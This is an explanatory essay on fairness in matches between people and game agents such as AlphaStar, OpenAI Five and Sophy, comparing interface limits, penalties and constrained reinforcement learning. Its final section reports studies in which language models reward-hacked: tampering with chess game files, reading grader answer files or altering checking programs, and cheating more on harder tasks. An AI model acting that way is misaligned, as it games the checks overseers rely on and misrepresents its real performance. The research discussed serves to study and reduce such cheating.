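Serral, one of the best players in the world, lost four of five games to AlphaStar. AlphaStar played three of them as Protoss, its strongest race on Battle.net. It lost the game it played as Terran, in which it failed to wall off its bases and built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack. Serral survived into the late game and began destroying AlphaStar's armies with more powerful units, but AlphaStar kept building the same units as before until it lost.

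If the league's Zerg agents had rarely reached the late game, training would have done little to teach the Terran agent how to play it. Neither more speed nor a tighter limit would have helped much with that. The four wins against such an opponent are still impressive, although a few games at a convention are weak evidence of how he would have done after studying the agent.

### Sophy's tactical mistakes

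Sophy had weaknesses in race strategy. Wurman and colleagues acknowledge that it tended to overtake at the first opportunity on a straight. This sometimes left its opponent enough road to drive in Sophy's slipstream, where there is less air resistance, and pass it back. Sophy also fought to pass drivers who were about to serve a penalty, when it could have waited for them to slow down.

The reward may explain some of this. Sophy earned a bonus for gaining ground on an opponent and lost the same amount for giving it back, but an agent that discounts the future cares more about the gain if it comes first. Suppose a pass earns 25 units now and the opponent takes them back five seconds later. With the discount used for Sony AI's later camera agent, 0.9896 for each tenth of a second, the whole exchange is worth

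25 − 25 × 0.9896⁵⁰ ≈ 10.

The agent gains net reward even though the cars end up in their original order. A collision penalty would not correct this, because both passes can happen without a collision.

### What players learned

Some of the strongest praise for AlphaStar's ideas was for the December agents, which played before DeepMind added the camera and the tighter cap. TLO said in DeepMind's first announcement that the agents had shown him strategies he had not thought of. In a statement quoted by Packt Hub, MaNa said he was impressed by the variety of strategies and had not expected "a very human style of gameplay". He also said he had realised how much his own play depended on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

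Players can borrow some of those ideas whatever the agent's speed. Readers who commented on Young (2019), in *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*, noticed that the December agents built more workers than a base needs. The extra workers can make raids less damaging and help the next base start faster, and building them takes no special skill with a mouse. An attack by three groups of Stalkers is much less useful to a human player. Human-like limits on an agent are useful in practice because they make it more likely that people can carry out what it discovers.

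In Dota 2, OpenAI Five gave more early gold and experience to support heroes, which human teams usually leave short so that their main attackers can grow stronger. It also grouped up to attack earlier than its opponents did. OpenAI reported both habits in June 2018, before it slowed the agent's reactions, so neither depended on the longer delay. A human team could try either one, though it might not work as well without the agent's coordination. OpenAI's account doesn't cover whether human players later copied them.

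Two drivers who raced Sophy in the 2021 time trials praised it on the Gran Turismo website, but in vague terms. Emily Jones said she got a lot of inspiration from its technique, and Igor Fraga said it had shown "new possibilities that we hadn't imagined before". The page is promotional, and neither driver names a corner or a braking point there.

An agent trained with no rules about contact could probably have taught drivers the same things about driving a fast lap, since there is nobody to hit on an empty track. Sophy's speed did not depend on quick reactions, so a person has some chance of copying its line. The collision penalties matter much more for lessons in overtaking, because the stewards would soon question a driver who learned to pass from one of the rougher agents.

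## What makes a match between a human and an agent fair?

There is no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers. Vinyals and colleagues give this as their reason for consulting professional players and Blizzard about AlphaStar's limits.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes a common view in sport that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Chess would be unfair if players received pieces according to how much weight they could lift, but nobody calls weightlifting unfair for favouring the strongest lifter. What counts as unfair therefore depends on the game, and its players may disagree, for instance about whether it is fair for an online game to sell advantages.

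Peter Stone, who later worked on Sophy, and colleagues faced the same problem when they proposed rules for soccer matches between robots and people. They wanted to preserve "the essence of the game". For example, a robot should not run much faster than a person, and robots should communicate with one another only through sounds that people can hear. If the robots won under such rules, most people would agree that they had won a real game of soccer.

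### Seven kinds of fairness

Canaan and colleagues sort the usual complaints about unfair matches into seven dimensions. Input fairness concerns the information each side receives, and output fairness concerns the speed, strength and precision with which it can act. Experience fairness concerns how much each side has practiced, while knowledge fairness covers material compiled by others, such as books of chess openings. Compute fairness means equal computing power. Psychological fairness concerns whether both sides can get tired or nervous, and common-sense fairness concerns whether both know things from outside the game, such as that dragons are usually dangerous.

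The table applies four of these to the later AlphaStar, the final OpenAI Five and Sophy.

| Dimension | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five | Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Camera view, but exact data instead of a picture | Exact data on everything visible, with no camera | Exact data on its tyres and on cars all around it |
| Output | Capped action rate, no misclicks | Fixed action rate and delay, no misclicks | Same car as its opponents, quicker reactions |
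| Experience | 44 days in its league | Ten months of training | 7 to 12 days of training in traffic |
| Knowledge | 971,000 human games to copy | Scripts for buying items, calculated odds for every draft | Exact map of the track edges |

The days and months in the table understate how much the agents practised, because they could play many games at once. AlphaStar's developers said that some of the December 2018 agents had trained for 200 years of game time, or about 10 million games at ten minutes each. A person who played eight hours a day for 20 years would play about 350,000 such games.

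Computing power is much harder to compare. Energy use is the natural measure, but nobody can say how much of a person's energy goes into playing the game rather than staying alive. The comparison also depends on whether training counts. On Battle.net, each AlphaStar agent ran on one high-end consumer graphics card, but DeepMind had trained each of the 12 agents in its league on 32 specialised processors.

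None of the three agents can get nervous. Ke Jie, a Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo, said that psychological factors were possibly "the weakest part of human beings". A developer could add random errors to an agent's judgement at tense moments, but Canaan and colleagues think this would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player. Humans, however, have the advantage in common sense. AlphaStar spent about five minutes trying to build a base where it could not build one, and a human beginner would probably have given up much sooner.

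People apply standards of fairness unevenly. Human sports use weight classes and drug bans to even out physical differences, but treat knowledge, practice and calm nerves as part of a player's skill. Spectators may admire a person for calculating further ahead, then call the same ability unfair in a machine. It is hard to see why long practice should disqualify an agent if it is a legitimate advantage for a human champion.

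Unequal knowledge of the opponent is a stronger complaint. Before the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue, IBM prepared openings specifically for Kasparov, though none of this preparation came up in the match. Kasparov argued that he should have been able to study the computer's earlier games. Familiarity with an opponent can matter a great deal. OpenAI Five lost very few of its public games, but one team beat it ten times in a row.

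### Matching people in every respect

The strictest standard would give the agent the same limits as a person in every respect. It appeals to anyone who wants the agent to win under human conditions, but after one difference is removed, people tend to notice another.

The camera view DeepMind gave AlphaStar, for example, stopped it from reading the whole map in detail. But according to *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, the agent could still click on an object when only a few pixels of it showed at the edge of the view, too few for a human expert to see. Players who studied suspected AlphaStar games on Battle.net noticed that it never used control groups, the numbered groups that let people select units quickly. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts knew of no high-level player who plays without them. AlphaStar didn't need them because its interface let it select units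 directly.

An agent could be made to use a simulated mouse and to work from a picture of the screen instead of exact game data. A critic could still object that humans, unlike the agent, have a blind spot and see less detail away from the centre of their vision. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair opponent would have to be essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a lifetime of human experience.

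They also warn that strict equality could hold up research. Requiring agents to play from pixels would have meant waiting for better computer vision, and requiring a robot arm at a keyboard would distract from the game. The concern about vision has less force now that Sony AI has trained agents to race from camera images. But a fair match can't require complete equality, so someone has to decide which differences matter in a particular game.

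In Go, few of the physical differences between a human and an agent affect fairness. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and using a camera and a robot arm instead would not have made it a better player or the match fairer. In StarCraft, players practise looking around the map and clicking accurately, so an agent that doesn't have to do either skips part of the game.

### Holding the agent below human limits

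Developers could avoid the search for exact equality by holding the agent clearly below human limits. Suppose that each side's strength is the sum of its decisions, D, and its mechanics, M, which include speed, accuracy and perception. Leaving luck aside, the agent wins when

D(agent) + M(agent) > D(human) + M(human).

If the agent's mechanics are no better than the human's, it can win only by making better decisions. The developers only need to limit the agent to a speed that is certainly lower than a human's, so they don't have to know exactly how fast people are.

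Korzekwa suggests finding such a limit for StarCraft by looking for the lowest speed at which people still win professional games. The lowest peak speed in combat he found for a winner was 215 APM, or about 18 counted actions in five seconds, though he may have missed a faster moment in the same game. Since the game counts an AlphaStar order as up to three actions, the equivalent cap would be between 6 and 18 orders every five seconds.

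An agent could probably still play well under that cap. Halving AlphaStar's normal limit barely weakened it in DeepMind's ablation, though DeepMind tested this only against other programs.

A low action cap would not be enough. An agent that acts slowly may still have better mechanics than a person if it never misclicks and knows every visible unit's exact health. The developers would need a low limit for each important advantage, which would bring back much of the list they were trying to avoid.

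A win would also be strong evidence that the agent made good decisions, but a loss would be only weak evidence that it made bad ones, since its handicap could make it lose even if it decided better than the human.

Chess players have a custom called playing at odds, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces. Tampere University's *Unfair advantages* uses it to distinguish two kinds of fairness. Odds make a game less fair as a competition, because they reduce the advantage the better player gets from skill, but they can make it feel fairer to the players. A handicapped agent is in the stronger player's position. A person may find it easier to accept losing to it, but has less reason to be proud of beating it.

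### Limits as part of the measurement

Some commentators on the AlphaStar matches thought that fairness was the wrong thing to argue about. They saw an action cap as a way to remove a confounding factor, something other than the skill under study that could explain the result. Choi similarly describes fairness as an important proxy for researching the right problems. On this view, games are useful because they contain simplified versions of harder problems, and superhuman play is not a goal in itself. A generous interface may remove those simplified problems from the game.

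The right limit then depends on the research question. A team testing whether its agent can out-plan people has a reason to slow it down, but a team developing methods for controlling machinery may not, since quick reactions and the ability to process huge amounts of data could be extremely useful there. Canaan and colleagues mention the writer Haomiao Huang, who thought it was good that AlphaStar had found a strategy that exploited its advantages so fully.

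A limit chosen for measurement doesn't have to resemble a human one. One reader of Korzekwa's article proposed replacing several human-like restrictions with a single signal delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds. This would make precise unit control less useful and give the agent more reason to plan ahead. The delay would be longer than human reaction times in a laboratory, but researchers would have only one number to adjust.

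This is a sound experimental design, but a good control does not guarantee a clear conclusion. Korzekwa concluded from his own analysis that either AI can plan ahead and balance competing priorities, or StarCraft requires less of this than people had thought. Canaan and colleagues go further and argue that success in any single game cannot establish human-level intelligence.

Treating fairness only as a question of measurement also ignores what the agent owes its opponents. Sony AI penalised its racing agent, Sophy, for collisions partly because other people were trying to race. A driver whom Sophy rams has a legitimate complaint even if the researchers learn what they wanted to know.

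### Is speed itself the skill?

A former semi-professional StarCraft player who replied to Korzekwa thought the whole debate over APM was misguided. In this player's view, being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very quickly. A beginner needs seconds to decide on a move that a professional, after years of practice, chooses almost instantly.

The player pointed out that MaNa and others can press keys extremely fast when the actions don't matter, but slow down in a fight because they have to work out what to do. By this argument, AlphaStar's fast unit control comes from fast thinking, and an agent with a mouse and human-like hands would make largely the same "inhuman" moves. The player compared this to speed chess against AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which would beat a person by calculating better moves faster, not by moving the pieces faster.

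Korzekwa's figures fit this argument, since the professionals he studied acted about twice as fast outside combat as in it. But orders in combat need more careful aim. Switching between two groups of units takes only a couple of key presses, while saving an injured unit may require clicking on a small, moving target. The slower rate could come from aiming, thinking or both. Researchers could test this by giving professionals software that moves the cursor to the nearest unit. If they hardly became faster in combat, thinking would be the more likely cause.

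The comparison with chess also holds up to a point, since nobody makes a chess computer calculate more slowly. Canaan and colleagues consider making the match more even by giving the human extra boards for trying out moves. In the extreme case they describe, the human may use any aid the computer has, and the same program could end up choosing both sides' moves.

Still, an agent can deserve a win that isn't very informative. Korzekwa argues that people already know computers are fast, and should be more interested in AI that makes better decisions. His critic partly agrees, and says that researchers who wanted to test long-term planning should have picked another game, such as Frozen Synapse, in which both sides plan their moves before seeing them carried out.

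The argument doesn't justify every mechanical advantage either. An agent that receives a unit's exact health as a number has an advantage because it doesn't have to look, not because it works out the unit's health faster than its opponent.

### Games as unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits explained why the most efficient way to win may not count as playing. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could carry it there, but the rules require the player to hit it with a club from far away. Players accept such rules because they make the game possible.

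For Suits, following the rules is part of what winning means. A runner who cuts across the middle of the track may reach the finish line first but has not won the race. Someone who cheats wants the result so much that they abandon the rules, so they are no longer really playing.

Video games complicate this account because the software enforces most of the rules. AlphaStar could not give itself extra resources, for example. But some of StarCraft's obstacles come from the player's body. Nobody wrote a rule against giving hundreds of accurate orders in a few seconds, because no person could do it. An agent without hands can avoid that obstacle and still obey every written rule.

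An action cap uses a rule to limit how fast an agent can act, because the agent lacks the physical limits that slow human players. This fits DeepMind's view that removing human limits changes the nature of the game. Human tournaments already have similar rules, and organisers have disqualified players for using mice programmed to carry out sequences of actions. Canaan and colleagues quote a Motherboard article that compared OpenAI Five to a whole team with programmable mice and telepathy.

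On a strict reading of Suits, the agent may not be playing, because it does not accept the rules for the sake of the game. Its developers accept them on its behalf. But this makes little difference to the human opponent, who is playing and can reasonably expect the other side to face the same obstacles.

Sportsmanship is harder to explain in terms of rules, because the way people race does not fit the idea that the written rules define the game. Under that idea, a driver who makes a selfish but legal move is playing properly, and one who breaks a rule by brushing another car has stopped playing.

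Fred D'Agostino offered an alternative in a 1981 article, *The Ethos of Games*. He argued that a game also has an ethos, the unwritten conventions by which players and officials apply its rules. Basketball players and referees, for instance, tolerate some contact that the rulebook forbids. Conduct can therefore be permitted, forbidden but acceptable, or unacceptable.

This describes racing much better. Sophy had to learn an ethos as well as the rules, and much of that ethos existed only in the judgement of drivers and stewards. That would explain why Sony AI's hand-written rules for assigning blame kept failing.

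An ethos can be bad, though. If all the drivers in a league came to accept shoving, D'Agostino's account would give a newcomer little ground for objecting. Using Suits's idea of obstacles, the newcomer could object that a driver who shoves a rival off the track gains the place without having to find a way past, which is the difficulty that makes racing worth doing.

### Who should set the limits?

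Developers have mostly set the limits for their own agents. Choi observes that most earlier work on game interfaces appeared in papers that tried to show a particular agent was fair, often with little explanation. Even TLO's approval of AlphaStar came from inside the team, and his statement that the agent "feels very fair" describes how the games felt, which researchers at Tampere University distinguish from fairness as a competition. Sony AI relied on test drivers from Polyphony Digital, which Sony also owns. Elon Musk himself proposed the conditions for Grok's League of Legends match.

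Loose limits on an agent make a win more likely, but its developer also wants people to believe the result, which is a reason to tighten them. Public criticism has strengthened that reason. OpenAI dropped most of its special rules after Dota players complained about them, and DeepMind tightened AlphaStar's limits after the first matches.

Viewers' opinions can at least show which advantages need attention. Korzekwa surveyed friends, colleagues and members of an online group about the first AlphaStar matches and received 20 usable answers. Respondents thought the matches had favoured AlphaStar, and rated its peak speed and camera handling as the most important factors. The sample was small and informal, but DeepMind restricted the same two things for the Battle.net test.

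Setting the values of the limits takes more expertise. Korzekwa found it hard to settle on a combat limit even after studying the replays. He expected DeepMind's advisers to have chosen well if they had watched the new agent or played against it while adjusting the limits, but he was less confident in numbers based on thought alone. Professionals like TLO therefore need to be closely involved in the design.

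Professionals with no share in the project, rather than those who worked on it, could test the agent and agree to the conditions before the match. A game's publisher could organise this, though it may not be neutral. Blizzard, for example, was DeepMind's partner and stood to gain from the publicity. The human opponents should also have a say in the conditions, including how many of the agent's earlier games they can study.

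Developers can also make their choices easier to check by publishing the exact limits on an agent and recordings of its games. Korzekwa used DeepMind's replays to compare AlphaStar with professionals in combat, a comparison missing from the company's own averages. Others could use the same recordings to apply a different standard of fairness.

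## Is it better to forbid unwanted play or to penalise it?

When players and developers agree that something is unfair, the developers still have to decide whether to make it impossible or only penalise it. DeepMind capped AlphaStar's actions, while Sony AI penalised Sophy for collisions. An agent has a different problem to solve under each method.

Let Π be the set of all policies an agent could learn. J_R(π) is the average total reward of a policy π, and J_C(π) is its average cost, such as the number of collisions per race. An interface limit removes some policies and leaves a smaller set, Π_L. The agent then looks for the policy that gives

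max J_R(π), for π in Π_L.

A penalty removes nothing, but it changes what the agent maximises:

max [J_R(π) − λJ_C(π)], for π in Π,

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. Under a limit, it makes no difference how much a forbidden policy would have gained. Under a penalty, the agent pays whenever the extra reward is larger than λ times the extra cost.

Even a very large penalty differs from a limit, because it can make an agent avoid situations where it might break the rule by accident. Sophy could hit a car by accident, so a very large penalty gave it a reason to stay away from other cars altogether. AlphaStar's cap gave it no reason to avoid a fight, because it could not exceed the cap by accident.

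### A shove at three prices

Suppose a racing agent is stuck behind a slower car, and passing it is worth 10 units of reward. Shoving the car gets the agent past 90% of the time and always causes contact. Trying to pass cleanly works 50% of the time and causes accidental contact 10% of the time. Staying behind earns no reward and causes no contact.

| Choice | Net reward | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | λ = 60 |
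|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shove | 9 − λ | **7** | −1 | −51 |
| Try a clean pass | 5 − 0.1λ | 4.8 | **4** | −1 |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The agent drives recklessly at the lowest penalty, cleanly at the middle one and timidly at the highest. It drives cleanly at any penalty between about 4.4 and 50, so the developer doesn't need to set the penalty precisely.

The range of penalties that makes a clean pass the best choice depends on the agent's skill. If a clumsier agent causes contact in 60% of its attempts at a clean pass, each attempt is worth 5 − 0.6λ. Shoving is the best choice at any penalty below 9 and staying behind is best at any penalty above it, so no penalty makes the agent try to pass cleanly. This could be part of the reason Sony AI's early agents were either too rough or too timid.

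Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same gap can occur in a very simple problem: minimising cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) below a chosen level. The right answer lies between the two ends of the range. But if sin(x) is penalised at a fixed rate instead of limited, the best answer is always at one end. Choosing x = π/2 breaks the limit, while x = 0 keeps sin(x) far lower than necessary and makes cos(x) as large as possible.

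### Masks and fines in a small strategy game

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared forbidding with penalising in µRTS, a minimal strategy game. The agents had to gather resources, but most of the commands they could give were invalid, for example because they addressed an empty square. Some agents were penalised for every invalid command. Others had a mask that reduced the probability of selecting or attacking an invalid unit to almost zero. The table shows the agents' average scores, with one point for each resource gathered and one for each resource delivered to the base.

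| Map | Mask | Fine of 0.01 | Fine of 0.1 | Fine of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

On the smallest map, a light penalty worked as well as the mask. With the heaviest penalty, the agents stopped giving invalid commands but also stopped gathering anything, much like the version of Sophy that parked at the side of the road.

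The failures on the larger maps had a different cause, since agents with no penalty failed there too. On the largest map, a unit chosen at random was valid only 2 times in 576, so the agents rarely found a reward to learn from. The mask made the search much smaller.

However, the agents trained with a mask did not learn to avoid invalid commands. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17. In a game of at most 200 steps, the agent tried to select an invalid unit about 150 times. A developer who relies on a limit therefore has to keep it in place whenever the agent plays.

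The experiment says little about temptation, because an invalid command never helps the agent, whereas a shove often does.

### Choosing a budget instead of a price

With a fixed price, the developer has to guess how the agent will respond. A constrained Markov decision process lets the developer choose the outcome instead. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget d, and the agent looks for the policy that gives

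max J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be profitable despite a fixed fine. In the constrained version, the developer sets a maximum acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car stays within that limit.

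Lagrangian methods, a common way to do this, keep adjusting the price while the agent learns:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With a budget of one contact per race and η = 0.5, an agent that averages three contacts sees the price rise by 1. If it later averages 0.6, the price falls by 0.2, and the agent can pay more attention to winning.

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) showed how hard it can be to set fixed penalties by hand. They worked with the games company Ubisoft on a character that had to reach a goal while meeting up to three other requirements, which were to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement. When the marker was the only requirement,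 every penalty size satisfied it and many also gave good performance. With the marker and lava requirements together, 2 of the 49 combinations worked, and with all three, none of the 343 did.

A budget for unwanted behaviour is easier to choose if the behaviour is measured by a yes-or-no question at each step, such as whether the character is standing in lava. The budget is then the share of the time the character may spend there.

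This approach could have saved training runs for Sophy. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a developer had to train a network seven times to find a suitable fixed penalty, while a constrained method needed only one run. Sophy took 7 to 12 days to learn to drive in traffic. Seven runs in a row would have taken 49 to 84 days, and Sony AI had only a week before the July race.

A limit on contact could still have produced a timid agent, because the agent could easily meet it by staying away from other cars. Roy and colleagues describe a related problem in which the main task can end up with almost no weight in training when there are many requirements. Their solution was to make success a requirement as well. Sony AI could have required a minimum team score along with a maximum rate of contact.

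But someone would still have had to decide which contacts counted against the budget. If every contact counted, the budget would include other drivers' mistakes, and stewards don't set an acceptable number of contacts per race. If only contacts that were Sophy's fault counted, Sony AI would have needed a rule for assigning blame, which it never managed to write.

An adjustable penalty could even have made the effects of a faulty blame rule worse. Once the agent found a way to ram cars without being blamed, its recorded violations would drop below the allowed limit, and the penalty would start shrinking towards zero. A fixed penalty would at least have kept its full weight for the collisions that the rule did catch.

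Sophy might also have met its budget in training but exceeded it against people. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model that satisfies a requirement on its training data may not do so on new data.

### Bursts and evasions

AlphaStar's first caps allowed bursts because they applied to windows of five seconds or more. Similarly, a budget for the average race allows individual races to exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of an agent with an average cost budget of 25 per episode. The agent has a cost of zero in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its average of 10 is well within the budget, although one episode in ten reaches four times the budget.

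They then measured five standard algorithms on simulated tasks in which a robot has to move around hazards. The worst tenth of episodes used between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget on average. Most of the algorithms also exceeded the budget when averaged over all episodes, so bursts were not their only problem. One of them, CPO, did keep its average to 19 on one task, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

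An agent may even have a reason to use up its budget. Take the skilled driver in the shove example, whose clean passes cause contact 10% of the time, and allow it 0.2 contacts per attempt. Its best policy is to shove in one attempt out of nine and pass cleanly in the rest, which causes

1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 0.1 = 0.2 contacts.

This earns about 5.4 units per attempt instead of 5. The agent meets its budget exactly while deliberately ramming every ninth opponent. The clumsier driver would earn the most by sometimes shoving and sometimes staying behind, so a budget would not make it pass cleanly either.

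A limit that applies to every episode prevents this kind of averaging. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two in a simple problem where an agent can keep collecting one unit of reward, each with one unit of damage, or stop. If the damage may never exceed 5, the agent collects five units and stops. If the damage only has to average 5, the best policy is to continue with a probability of 5/6 each time. The chance of exceeding 5 in any one episode is then

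(5/6)⁶ ≈ 33%.

In racing, a strict limit could, for example, end the agent's race after its third contact. But that would also punish the agent when other drivers ran into it, and could make it timid again. Tetteh and Fleming found that as the constraints on navigation got stricter, the robots became nearly useless before their worst episodes came within budget. Stricter constraints worked in some simulated running tasks, where episodes both safe and successful were already common. A strict limit on contact therefore probably makes sense only for an agent that can already race well with little contact.

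A budget, whether strict or average, does not limit an offence that the cost function leaves out. Early versions of Sophy evaded each of Sony AI's blame rules by committing offences that the rule did not count.

### Matching the constraint to the behaviour

An interface limit suits behaviour that the interface can measure exactly and that isn't essential to the game. The software can count actions, delay them or hide part of the map without knowing why the agent acted. The developers may still set a bad limit, as DeepMind did with its first caps, but they can correct it without interpreting what happened in the game.

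A penalty is better for behaviour that even a good player cannot always avoid. A racing game could forbid contact by letting cars pass through one another, but then no driver would have to find a way past or defend a position. Sony AI needed to discourage contact without making it impossible.

When the same act can be fair or foul depending on context, someone has to judge it. A driver who brakes early may be careful or may want the car behind to hit them. Human stewards can tell the difference more reliably than the rules Sony AI tried, but they are too slow to judge every contact in training. Sony AI therefore used penalties in training and asked people to choose among the trained agents.

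Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences with no clear threshold, and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They also object to penalties for requirements because a developer can quietly relax a requirement by lowering the penalty, which looks like ordinary tuning. Raising a published limit is much easier to notice.

Racing uses both penalties and outright bans. The seriousness of light contact is a matter of degree, but deliberately ramming a rival is never acceptable. Sony AI notes that officials usually penalise drivers who are too aggressive, but disqualify them in extreme cases.

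### Is sportsmanship part of the goal?

A well-known principle in reinforcement learning is that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the example of a chess program rewarded for taking pieces, which might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

Sophy's collision penalties fit this principle even though they concern how the agent drives, because clean driving was part of Sony AI's goal. Sony AI wanted a win that stewards and other drivers would accept, and a driver who wins by ramming has not achieved that. Clean driving matters even when it doesn't help the agent win, unlike taking pieces in chess, which matters only because it helps a player win.

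One way to apply the principle is to ask whether the developers would still care about a behaviour if the agent could win just as well without it. By this test, Sophy's passing bonus was advice about how to win. It had the kind of side effect Sutton and Barto warn about, because Sophy tended to overtake at the first opportunity, even when its rival could pass it straight back. AlphaStar's human prior was also advice about how to play, although the agent would have been far weaker without it.

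Action caps do not break the principle, because they change the game the agent has to win rather than its reward.

Roy and colleagues discuss the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal can be expressed as a single number to maximise. They argue that, even if this is true, developers should not feel obliged to specify behaviour that way, because the right reward may be too complicated for a person to devise. Sony AI's collision penalties, for example, roughly approximated a judgement that nobody could put into a formula.

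### Language models that tamper with the game

Language models have shown the same problem in chess. In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research had models play Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. According to a summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview often tampered with the game instead of accepting defeat, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after a hint that normal play would fail.

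AlphaStar was also trained to win, but its interface only let it give commands within the game. The chess models could also access the files behind the game. The simplest remedy is to limit the interface by running the game on a separate computer that accepts only legal moves.

Closing off such shortcuts can work very well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on computing tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file meant for the grader. Restricting access to files, protecting the grading system and checking each step reduced the rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed about 83% of the tasks with or without these restrictions.

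The limits did not stop the models from looking for shortcuts. All 13 cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, including two that had not cheated on the standard ones. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested newer models in a sealed environment, and nearly all of them still tried to find the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. As with the mask in µRTS, a limit can stop an action from working without teaching the agent not to try it.

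Instructions take less work than sealing the environment but are less reliable. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted opportunities to cheat in three text-based puzzles, including the word game Wordle. The five models they tested cheated less when told to follow the rules, and even less when told explicitly not to cheat, but they did not stop. They also cheated more often as the puzzles became harder. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference.

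Roth and colleagues point out that ordinary instructions describe what to do without listing everything that is forbidden. A model that finds the answer in a hidden file has to infer that it isn't allowed to read the file. Similarly, racing drivers have to work out for themselves what etiquette forbids.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that penalties during training worked better than instructions. The study used a number puzzle in which a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but could also alter the puzzle or the program that checked the answer. The model was a small open one that had already seen some examples of cheating. An honest solution earned 1, a failure earned 0, and a detected cheat earned 1 − p, where the penalty p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

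Both instructions and penalties reduced cheating to below 20%. With strict instructions, however, the model stopped solving puzzles honestly, and with milder ones it solved about 40%. With penalties, its honest results kept improving. Removing the examples of cheating before training worked best, as the model then hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

Even with the largest penalty, cheating earned the model 0.25, more than it got for failing. A model that could not solve a puzzle still scored higher by cheating, so the penalties probably worked because the model became good enough to solve most puzzles honestly. The clumsy driver in the shove example had no honest way to succeed.

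Khalifa and colleagues could also detect every offence exactly, whereas Sony AI had no such test for a foul. Cheating in Khalifa's puzzle always involved changing a file in a way the task did not allow, so the researchers could find it by comparing the file with the original. A chess organiser could similarly replay the recorded moves to check that they lead to the position on the board.
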